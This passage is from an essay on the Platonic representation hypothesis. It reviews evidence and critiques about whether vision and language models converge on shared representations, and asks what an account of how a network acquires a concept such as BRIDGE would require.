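They tested 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. One common global measure compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before correction and 0.45 after. For neighbour overlap, which measures how often two models agree on an item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Unrelated models would share only about 1% of neighbours on this test (10 ÷ 1,023), so chance has little effect on this measure. They found the same contrast between the two measures when they compared video and language models, though only the larger video models showed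 the trend in neighbour overlap.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. An image model and a language model might both place a railway bridge closest to a viaduct, but differ in how close they place the two. The researchers call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis.

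Later papers dispute how much the correction shows. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures compare different things, so the contrast between them isn't only about scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting the best match across layers can make the global trend disappear, so global convergence remains an open question. They also respond to *Back into Plato's Cave*, a critique which cited evidence that neighbour overlap collapsed when researchers tested more items. Ten neighbours are 1% of 1,000 items but only 0.001% of a million, so models tested on a million items have to agree about much finer differences.

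Even genuine convergence could have causes other than a shared reality, such as architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. It concludes that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared architecture and data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), however, used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained networks. The amount of similarity that architecture accounts for can therefore vary greatly with the measure.

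Shared data is harder to rule out. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* compares some models trained on very different collections, but says separating shared data from the shared structure of the world remains an open question. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a more direct method, training pairs of models while controlling how much their data or tasks overlap. But even collections with no examples in common may come from people who photograph the same kinds of things and caption what interests them. Models trained on them could converge because they have learned a perspective that people share.

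Models that learn directly from an environment may be less open to this problem. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence of convergence among networks that learn to predict what happens in the same environment, although their architecture limited how far they converged. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews proofs that representations converge if training reaches the best possible result and the data arises in a suitable way. According to that paper, researchers don't yet fully know how far convergence extends in practice.

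Convergence also doesn't determine what models' states represent or guarantee that the models will reason alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a state represents, people applying the Platonic hypothesis may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and that the similarity was mainly in the layers that process the input before the models reach a decision.

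### What an account of acquisition would need

An explanation of how a network acquired the concept BRIDGE could be free of anyone's perspective even if it began with someone's choice of question. Researchers would have to specify which ability they are explaining, on what inputs and to what precision, so that anyone could check the explanation. They would then have to identify the state behind that ability in a way that doesn't depend on one researcher's dictionary or choice of units. If several descriptions fit equally well, researchers could claim only what those descriptions have in common.

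The explanation would also have to show how errors in training produced that state as one reusable representation. Comparing training runs would give better evidence than recording a single run, because researchers could change the architecture, data source and environment structure separately. If the same variable appeared only in networks trained on texts by the same authors, those authors' habits would explain it better than the nature of bridges would.

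Finally, the account would need a rule for assigning content that doesn't rely on anyone's label for the state. The history of selection could provide one, if it showed what the state had to track to persist and when applying the state would be a mistake. A natural latent could show that the data contained something that different learners could track, but not whether it was the bridges or the reports. Egan could accept everything in the account except this rule, because she treats content as a gloss.

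The network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which learned to add by rotation, comes closest to having an explanation free of anyone's perspective. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the explanation of its algorithm as an example of a faithful one. But that explanation doesn't settle whether the network's states are about numbers or only about the symbols people use for them.
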